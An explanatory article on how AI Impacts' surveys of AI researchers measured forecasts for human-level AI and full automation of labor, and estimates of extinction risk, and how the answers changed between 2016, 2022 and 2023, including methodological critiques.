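# How surveys of AI researchers on timelines and catastrophic risk changed after ChatGPT

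## What the surveys asked, and how answers became a forecast

In October 2023, AI researchers gave dates for human-level AI that were 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, than those a similar group had given in the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, on 30 November 2022. The researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, did not rise.

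Both findings come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run with outside collaborators since 2016. The group emails people who recently published at leading AI venues and asks them when AI will be able to do various things and how well or badly it will turn out for humanity. It has kept the questions nearly identical from wave to wave, which makes the waves comparable. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another team surveyed a similar population in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so much of its data is not comparable with ESPAI's.

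### The three waves

The first wave ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 352 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences between 12 June and 3 August 2022 and got 738 responses. The third wave ran from 5 October 2023, when the first announcement emails went out, to 24 October. The first invitations followed on 11 October, and most people got theirs on the 15th. This wave included authors from six venues and drew 2,778 respondents. A fourth wave took place in 2024, but its results were still forthcoming when AI Impacts published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025.

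ChatGPT appeared almost four months after the second wave closed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that presents the 2023 results, lists other developments before the third wave opened, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. It also lists two widely signed open letters from 2023, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause on giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's short statement on AI risk. Governments in the US, the UK and the EU had also started to work on regulation.

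Researchers answered the 2022 survey before ChatGPT existed, but many newspaper readers saw the results afterwards. AI Impacts keeps a list of places that cited the survey, and nine of its ten entries are press pieces from 2023: five in *The New York Times* and one each in Bloomberg, Vox, *The Economist* and Politico. Readers who met the figures during the excitement over ChatGPT could easily have taken them for the profession's reaction to it.

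AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each wave. Some people may well have answered twice, but the published comparisons are between whole groups of respondents. This design, known as a repeated cross-section, can show that opinion in the field changed, but not which researchers changed their minds.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

ESPAI has two definitions of human-level AI, one about tasks and one about jobs, and different respondents get different ones.

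The concept defined in terms of tasks is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents should ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether any company has bought the machines. Finally, they should assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a war to set research back by decades should leave that out of the answer.

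This definition sets a high bar. Grace and her co-authors adapted it from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which required only that a machine carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues pointed out that a less demanding definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. This matters when comparing an ESPAI date with a forecast of "AGI" from another source.

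The definition about jobs is called full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility also apply to FAOL, but the assumption about undisrupted science does not.

The preceding questions also differ. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that will happen. So just before the FAOL question, they have spent a minute or two thinking about the job they find hardest to automate.

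In all three waves, respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI. The two milestones look nearly identical on paper, since jobs consist of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the HLMI figures have had far more coverage than the FAOL figures, so a news story that gives a single date from this survey most likely means HLMI.

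### Two ways to ask for a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year, and there are two ways to collect them.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the survey sets the probabilities and respondents fill in the years. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asks in how many years they expect a "small chance (10%)", an "even chance (50%)" and a "high chance (90%)" that the milestone will have been reached. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that AI will reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last figure is 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier wave, which the team has kept so that the waves stay comparable.

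Half the respondents get each framing, at random, and they keep it for the whole survey. The framing strongly affects the answers, even though both versions ask for points on the same curve of probability against time. The fixed-years framing reliably produces later dates. In the 2023 data, the median respondent who was asked about the year 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by then. Adamczewski found that among respondents who had to supply the year themselves, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of even-odds dates, so the great majority had named an earlier year. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate. They averaged over the two, and the later waves do the same.

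Both framings measure time from the day of the survey, so a respondent who answered "20 years" in both 2022 and 2023 would have forecast 2042 the first time and 2043 the second.

AI Impacts also assigns most of the other questions at random, which lets it ask more questions without making the survey longer for each respondent. It says most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a low count beside a result usually means that few people saw the question, not that many skipped it. The counts rose between waves, from 461 usable answers on HLMI and 202 on FAOL in 2022 to 1,714 and 774 in 2023.

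### From three numbers to a curve

The team first corrects or drops a few faulty answers. Some people type "2033" instead of a number of years, and the team converts that to 10. Others give a lower probability that something will have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, so the team drops those answers.

The next step is to turn each person's three points into a full curve. The team uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, often with a long tail into the distant future. Two numbers fix the curve: one controls its shape, the other stretches it along the time axis. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software looks for the gamma curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

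(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points, so it often misses one of the respondent's answers. Respondents never see the fitted curve. Adamczewski checked the fits for 2023 and found the typical one acceptable and some poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. In the worst cases he looked at, the curve always missed at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point. The final forecast barely changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, so curve fitting is probably not the main problem.

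The last step matters more. For each future year, the team takes the probability from every respondent's curve and computes the plain average:

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

G is the aggregate forecast. The headline date, the year with "a 50% chance of HLMI", is the year in which G crosses 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. The first thinks HLMI is close, and answers 10% in 4 years, 50% in 10 years and 90% in 20 years. The second answers 10% in 20 years, 50% in 50 and 90% in 100. Gamma curves happen to fit both sets of answers almost exactly, and the average comes out like this (rounded to the nearest five points):

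| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The aggregate reaches 50% in year 20, when one respondent thinks HLMI will almost certainly be here and the other thinks it almost certainly won't. Their own even-odds dates were years 10 and 50, which average to year 30. So the aggregate date is not the date a typical researcher would give, and it doesn't mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by then.

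Different respondents also determine the two ends of the aggregate curve. The aggregate passes 10% around year 6, when the second respondent's curve is still close to zero, so that date comes almost entirely from the first respondent. It doesn't pass 90% until around year 80, and by then only the second respondent's curve is keeping it from being higher. In the real survey, the year with a "10% chance of HLMI" likewise depends mostly on the people who expect HLMI soon.

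Averaging the years instead is difficult because some respondents answer "never". The team entered this as 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data, so a handful of such answers can dominate the average. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean, by Adamczewski's count, was about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a "never" counts as zero. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability in each year, which gives a steeper and more confident curve, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement and calls the mean a reasonable option.

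Small choices in the processing can shift the dates slightly even when the answers stay the same. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then as 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning. Both years are still cited.

### The questions about risk

For the questions about risk, respondents give probabilities directly, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the median and mean of their answers without using the methods described above.

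The oldest of these questions has been in all three waves, and every respondent gets it. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possibilities for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run": extremely good, good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance and extremely bad. The questionnaire gives examples only for extremely good (a rapid rise in human flourishing) and extremely bad (human extinction).

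Extinction is only an example here. A respondent who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be extremely bad can include it in the same category, and readers couldn't tell from the answer.

Partly to find out what people had in mind, AI Impacts added more direct questions in 2022 about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version gives the cause as "future AI advances", and the loss-of-control version gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A hundred-year version, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. Each respondent gets only one of the three, at random.

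AI Impacts included the phrase about disempowerment to cover futures that are in effect the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

The loss-of-control and hundred-year versions each describe a special case of the general one, so a consistent person can't give either of them a higher probability than the general version. Group results can still show a higher probability for a special case, because different people answer each version, and in 2022 each of the two versions then in use had fewer than 170 respondents. The hundred-year version is the only risk question with a deadline. On all the others, a respondent can give the same probability whether HLMI is ten years away or a hundred.

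## How much earlier researchers expected human-level AI

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the year with a 50% chance of FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues list the dates for all three waves in the journal version of their paper, which came out in October 2025:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
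| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The text of the same paper gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 FAOL forecast. AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI forecast as 2059, and starting from that year gives a shift of 12 years instead of 13.

### Dates and waits

The forecast date for HLMI came forward by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the fourteen months or so before the 2023 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, mostly because time had passed between the surveys. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

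The two headline shifts also look more alike when measured as waits. The wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93 and the wait for HLMI from 37 to 24, so both shrank by about a third. FAOL's forecast date moved by 48 years and HLMI's by 13 because FAOL started much further away.

The FAOL figure is still the less reliable one. The date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the 48-year drop that followed reversed that rise. Measured from 2016, the date came forward by 22 years. The samples were also small, with 97 people answering the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

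Unlike the 50% years, the years by which respondents gave a 10% chance were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, by two years for HLMI and one for FAOL, though they were earlier than in 2022. This is partly because respondents in 2023 could not name a year before 2023, and the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI did fall from nine years in 2016 to four in 2023. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. That year has passed without HLMI, which was the likely outcome under their forecast.

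Grace and colleagues checked whether the shift could be an accident of who happened to answer. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the highest and lowest answers in each group, so that "never" answers don't dominate the averages. They ran the test only on respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing. For HLMI, the trimmed average was 12.5 years lower in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL, it was 37.5 years lower, with an interval from 13 to 62 years.

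So chance is a poor explanation for the HLMI shift, and probably for the FAOL shift too, though the size of the FAOL shift is very uncertain. The test seems to compare the number of years from each survey to the predicted date, rather than the predicted dates themselves. If so, about a year of each difference is just the time that passed between the surveys.

### Narrow tasks and single occupations

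ESPAI also covers narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, and in the aggregate forecast, 33 of them had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

The expected dates for these tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was 1.0 year earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey, they found that 15 were now later.

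A task that people expect in five or ten years can't move forward by many years, so a small average change isn't surprising. The evidence for any one task is also thin. Each task got only about 250 estimates in 2023, and Yuen's test again used only the fixed-probabilities framing. Seven of the 32 tasks pass the usual threshold of p = .05, all of them with shorter waits in 2023. One or two should pass by chance, so there probably was some general movement. But none would pass under a strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so it's hard to say with confidence which tasks were affected.

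The clearest of the seven is writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. The trimmed average for this task fell by six years, and AI Impacts puts the new date at about 2030. Four of the others also involve language: transcribing speech, translating speech with the help of subtitled films, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions with no settled answer. The last two are making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle and having a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres.

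Among occupations, the big change was in the forecast for the respondents' own, AI researcher. Its trimmed average moved about 22 years earlier, with an interval from 9 to 35. Forecasts moved about six years earlier for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople, and didn't change for truck drivers. For the job they had named as one of the last to be automated, respondents gave a date about 32 years earlier, though with a very wide interval.

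This could be good evidence, since AI researchers know their own work better than they know surgery. But "AI researcher" also had the latest date of the four occupations, and the latest dates may have had the most room to move, as with HLMI and FAOL.

### Wording moves the date more than the year did

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, 17 years away. Those given the fixed-years framing put it at 2057, 34 years away. This 17-year difference between two wordings of the same question is larger than the 13-year change in the forecast between the two surveys. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger still, at 69 years.

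FAOL answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the raw 2023 data that Adamczewski published, respondents asked how many years it would be until FAOL had a 50% chance of having happened gave a median answer of 70 years. Those asked how likely FAOL was within 50 years gave a median answer of 10%.

The survey also offers a third way to estimate a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each answer at a constant rate and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. It isn't quite the same event, though, because most areas could reach human level while some tasks remain out of reach.

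Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that most respondents have no settled view and make one up on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, more of whom supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. The words' different connotations can sway people who lack firm convictions, but wouldn't change the answers of people who have them. The survey gives some support to this explanation, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

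The shift is credible even though the answers depend on how the question is framed, because both surveys used the same wordings and gave each one to the same share of respondents. A framing that adds years to everyone's answer has little effect on the difference between the surveys, as long as it adds about the same number of years each time.

In Grace's first results for 2022, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 29 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 46 in the fixed-years framing. By 2023 both figures had fallen by 12 years, to 17 and 34. Even the more conservative half of the 2023 sample, who were given the fixed-years framing, expected a shorter wait than the whole 2022 sample had.

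The 2023 survey added authors from four more venues, but authors from the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the rest. For FAOL, the two groups were six years apart, which is small compared with the 48-year drop between the waves.

All this makes the survey much better evidence that the date moved than evidence of where the date is.

### One date from two questions

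Adamczewski thinks the survey should have a single headline forecast. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, much like the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which the team already averages. Publishing the two results separately lets readers choose the one they like.

People who cite the 2023 results seem to choose the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, though this is a small sample.

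His own version pools the two sets of answers with equal weight and uses the median instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The team's method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The pooled forecast therefore reaches 20% and 50% much later than the HLMI forecast, but reaches 80% at about the same time.

He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 without the middle year, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

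Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling but, as before, very little in using the median, a choice that greatly affects the new dates. Part of the apparent precision of "2048 to 2103" therefore comes from a step he barely defends. The median can also hide a split among respondents, as it does for FAOL in 2080 and 2100, where the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%.

His complaint about selective reporting is more convincing than the date he proposes instead. He reanalysed only the 2023 wave, so his work can't show how far a pooled forecast would have moved since 2022. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier, so a pooled forecast very likely would have too.

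### How the milestone forecasts turned out

It is too early to check the HLMI forecast, but many of the narrower forecasts can now be checked. In June 2023, Alexander compared progress on the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey with the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of each (not the aggregate forecast). Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. They had expected AI to write good high school history essays in 2023, and he judged that it reached that level that year. The only result far outside their range was for the video game Angry Birds. AI was not yet beating the best humans at it, though respondents had been 90% sure that it would be by then.

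The research group Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. Its post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) counted ten tasks that AI could do by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. It also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if the predicted time until each task had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.26) or divided by 1.5 (0.29).

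The score of 0.21 is decent for predicting the general pace of progress, but giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have produced the same score. The post's method rounds the forecasts down, which lowers the respondents' measured accuracy somewhat. The grading is also partly subjective, since Rethink Priorities did not count the history essay as done.

The 2022 forecasts look much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by June 2023, all earlier than respondents predicted. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already done some of the tasks when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT did five more tasks within months of the survey, though respondents had expected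 those to take between four and ten years.

This comparison is unfair in one respect, because less than a year had passed and none of the 2022 dates had arrived, so Alexander could catch forecasts that were too late but not ones that were too early. But it is hard to excuse the poker answer on those grounds.

Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something of medium difficulty, and give the same number whenever someone asks. If so, their predicted dates should move one year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, about half the shift this explanation predicts. The 2023 result is more interesting because this habit alone would have pushed the HLMI date later.

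Predicted dates for mathematics changed the most between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median date for AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027. The Putnam is a contest for university students, and its problems are very hard but have known solutions. In July 2024, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level. Given these results, the 2022 survey's date for the Putnam looks about right, and the 2016 survey's looks decades too late.

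In 2023 the team added a harder task, in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans." Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected this around 2050, about 20 years after they expected AI to write a bestselling novel. That is slightly later than their date for HLMI, even though HLMI is supposed to cover every task.

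A proof that a mathematician and an AI found together would not meet the condition about human input. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used looser wording. It asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and the median expert gave that a 60% chance.

A third mathematical task also requires AI to work independently. It must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove," so answering questions people have already posed would not be enough, however hard they are. The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey.

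Yuen's test showed practically no change between 2022 and 2023 in researchers' forecasts for proving theorems, and the change for the Putnam competition could easily have been due to chance. After ChatGPT, researchers moved their forecasts earlier most clearly for language tasks and left those for mathematics roughly unchanged.

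## Why estimates of extinction risk did not rise with shorter timelines

Researchers moved their dates for HLMI 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the median probability they gave that its long-run impact would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Other summaries of the same answers did change, and news reports often mix up these figures.

### Four summaries of one question

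The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) points out, a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

Suppose five researchers put the risk of extinction at 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 53%. Four of them give a chance above zero, two give at least 10%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the last researcher lowers their estimate to 28% and nobody else changes theirs, the mean falls to 9% and the other three figures stay the same.

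The real figures for the "extremely bad" category were:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any chance above zero | 75% | 64% or more |
| Gave at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |

In 2022, AI Impacts found that a quarter of respondents gave the worst category a probability of 0%. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that 64% gave a nonzero probability to both the best and the worst category. At most 36% can therefore have given the worst category 0%, so these figures don't show whether that share rose or fell.

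The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, before ChatGPT, then fell back to 9% in 2023. Much of the rise probably came from respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more. Their share grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts. A group that size adds at least 4.5 points to the mean, about a third of the 2022 total. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that only one respondent in ten gave a chance of 25% or more, so the share at 50% or more had very likely shrunk.

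A few extreme answers can't explain the drop from 48% to 38%, because an answer of 90% counts the same as an answer of 10% in this measure. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a ten-point drop is more than four times its standard error. Researchers from the four added venues could account for part of the drop, but the detailed comparison of old and new venues published by Grace and colleagues doesn't test this because it covers only forecast dates.

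The average probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome also fell slightly in 2023. They had moved a little towards the middle of the scale rather than become more optimistic.

### Asking about extinction directly

Answers to the more direct questions about extinction or disempowerment hardly moved at all. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the exact figures:

| Version | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | At least 10%, 2023 |
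|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | new in 2023 | 14.4% | new in 2023 | 5% | 41% |

Only 149 people answered the general version of the question in 2022, and 162 answered the loss-of-control version. A real change of about four points in either mean could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a large rise is unlikely.

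The mean answers from 2023 seem inconsistent. The three direct questions about extinction have means of 14% to 19%, while the "extremely bad" category in the main question has a mean of 9%, even though extinction should mostly fit inside that category. Nearly everyone answered both the main question and one of the direct ones. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

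The question format may partly explain the gap between answers to the two kinds of question in 2023. The main question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster means giving less to the others. A direct question asks for a single number. Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose control of its future without the result being extremely bad. Whatever its cause, the gap is at least as large as the change in the main question's mean since 2022.

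The loss-of-control version of the question also drew higher estimates than the general version, even though the general version includes that scenario. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be noise in the small samples or the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging a specific and vivid story more likely than a vague one. The same gap appeared in 2023, when the two versions received 1,321 and 661 answers, which makes noise much less plausible. Naming a cause of extinction seems to make people give extinction a higher probability.

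### Why an earlier date need not mean a higher risk

Because the main question assumes that HLMI will exist, its date drops out of the answer.

Take a researcher who thinks that HLMI, whenever it comes, has a 5% chance of leading to disaster. Between two surveys she becomes convinced that it is coming sooner. To keep the sums simple, suppose that only HLMI could cause the disaster and that the disaster would follow soon after. Then her probability of disaster within T years is

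P(disaster within T years) = P(HLMI within T years) × P(disaster if HLMI exists)

and her answers would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 30 years | 40% | 60% |
| HLMI within 100 years | 80% | 90% |
| Disaster, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% |
| Disaster within 100 years | 4% | 4.5% |
| Disaster within 30 years | 2% | 3% |

Her answer to the main question stays at 5%. Her answer to the hundred-year version rises by half a percentage point, which she would very likely round away. Only a question with a much nearer deadline would show the change clearly, and ESPAI has no such question. Someone already sure that HLMI would come eventually also has no reason to change their answers to the general and loss-of-control versions.

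So answers to the hundred-year version of the question are the most likely to shift when only timelines change, but there are none from before ChatGPT to compare them with.

An earlier date could still raise estimates of the risk, because many people who worry about AI think that a fast arrival leaves less time to make it safe. Suppose the researcher puts the chance of disaster at 8% if HLMI comes within 30 years and at 3% if it comes later. With a 40% chance of an early arrival, her answer to the main question is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%. With a 60% chance, it is 6%. Even a respondent who thinks haste is dangerous might therefore raise her estimate by only one percentage point. Since the median tends to be a round number like 5% or 10%, it could easily stay the same.

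A researcher can expect advanced AI sooner and keep the same risk estimate without contradicting herself, but nothing in the results shows that respondents reasoned this way. This reasoning also doesn't explain why fewer respondents, as a share of the total, put the risk at 10% or more.

Respondents' expectations about what would happen after HLMI are consistent with extinction risk estimates not rising as timelines shortened. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that HLMI would make technological progress speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. In both 2016 and 2022, the median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2023. Researchers had changed their view of when HLMI would arrive, but these answers give no sign that they had changed their view of how suddenly the world would change afterwards.

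### Support for safety research grew before ChatGPT

ESPAI also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research, meaning research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems, compared with now. In 2016, 49% of respondents chose "more" or "much more". Grace and colleagues report 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, though AI Impacts' own page on the 2022 survey has 69% for that year. The share choosing "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. Almost all of the growth in support had therefore happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

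Opinion followed a similar pattern on an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He warns that a very capable system will pursue the goal it was given and may wreck whatever the goal left out, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers rated this problem as more important and harder in 2022 than in 2016, but their views changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share calling it very important, or among the most important problems in the field, was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. In both years, most respondents didn't think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

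Concern rose more in the six years before ChatGPT than in the year after it. Without the 2022 survey, a reader comparing 2016 with 2023 would see a big increase in support for safety research and might well attribute it to ChatGPT.

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022.

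Respondents were also divided about how fast AI should progress. The 2023 survey added a question about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues report that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Many respondents who wanted more safety research therefore did not want AI itself to slow down.

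*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Comparing this result with ESPAI's 35% does not show that opinion had swung, because ESPAI offered no option to stop and asked about AI progress as a whole. Measuring a trend would require asking similar groups of people the same question each time.

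### Do the questions invite high answers?

After the 2023 results were published, several researchers objected to the risk questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected to the instruction to assume HLMI, which not all researchers think will be built, and said that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

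Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

The objection about the HLMI assumption is probably the weakest of these, at least as an explanation of the numbers, because the direct extinction questions don't contain that assumption and their medians are 5% and 10%. But Dietterich is right about the headlines. Scientific American's summary of them is that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, which leaves out the assumption if the 5% comes from the main question.

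The loss-of-control version of the question says a little about how extinction would happen, and respondents gave higher estimates for it. Addressing Van Erven's point by describing the mechanism in more detail might therefore have made the results more alarming.

Serious evidence supports the worry about wording, and Grace and colleagues cite some of it themselves. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and his co-authors asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

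Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, but they think that training in AI and in working with numbers may partly protect them. Their main defence is that the answers are similar across question wordings and groups of respondents. Four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. On the extinction questions, the median was 5% in both universities and industry, and 5% for respondents who took their first degree in North America or Europe. It was 10% for those who took it in Asia.

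Seniority made little difference on the main question. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and a somewhat lower 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field.

Grace and colleagues also argue that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if inexperience with tiny probabilities were inflating the answers. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% for those who had thought about it little. But in one of the paper's tables, 71% of the first group give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure can't be right, because another table puts the group's median for the same outcome at 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or less. It also doesn't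 fit with the 38% of all respondents who gave the outcome at least a 10% chance.

The agreement between the four questions is good evidence that the result did not come from a few unusual groups, but it does much less to rule out an effect of wording. All four questions mention human extinction, and none first shows respondents the odds of an asteroid strike or a plane crash. If leaving out such comparisons inflates the answers, it would inflate all four, and they would still agree. Karger's experiment has not been run on AI researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

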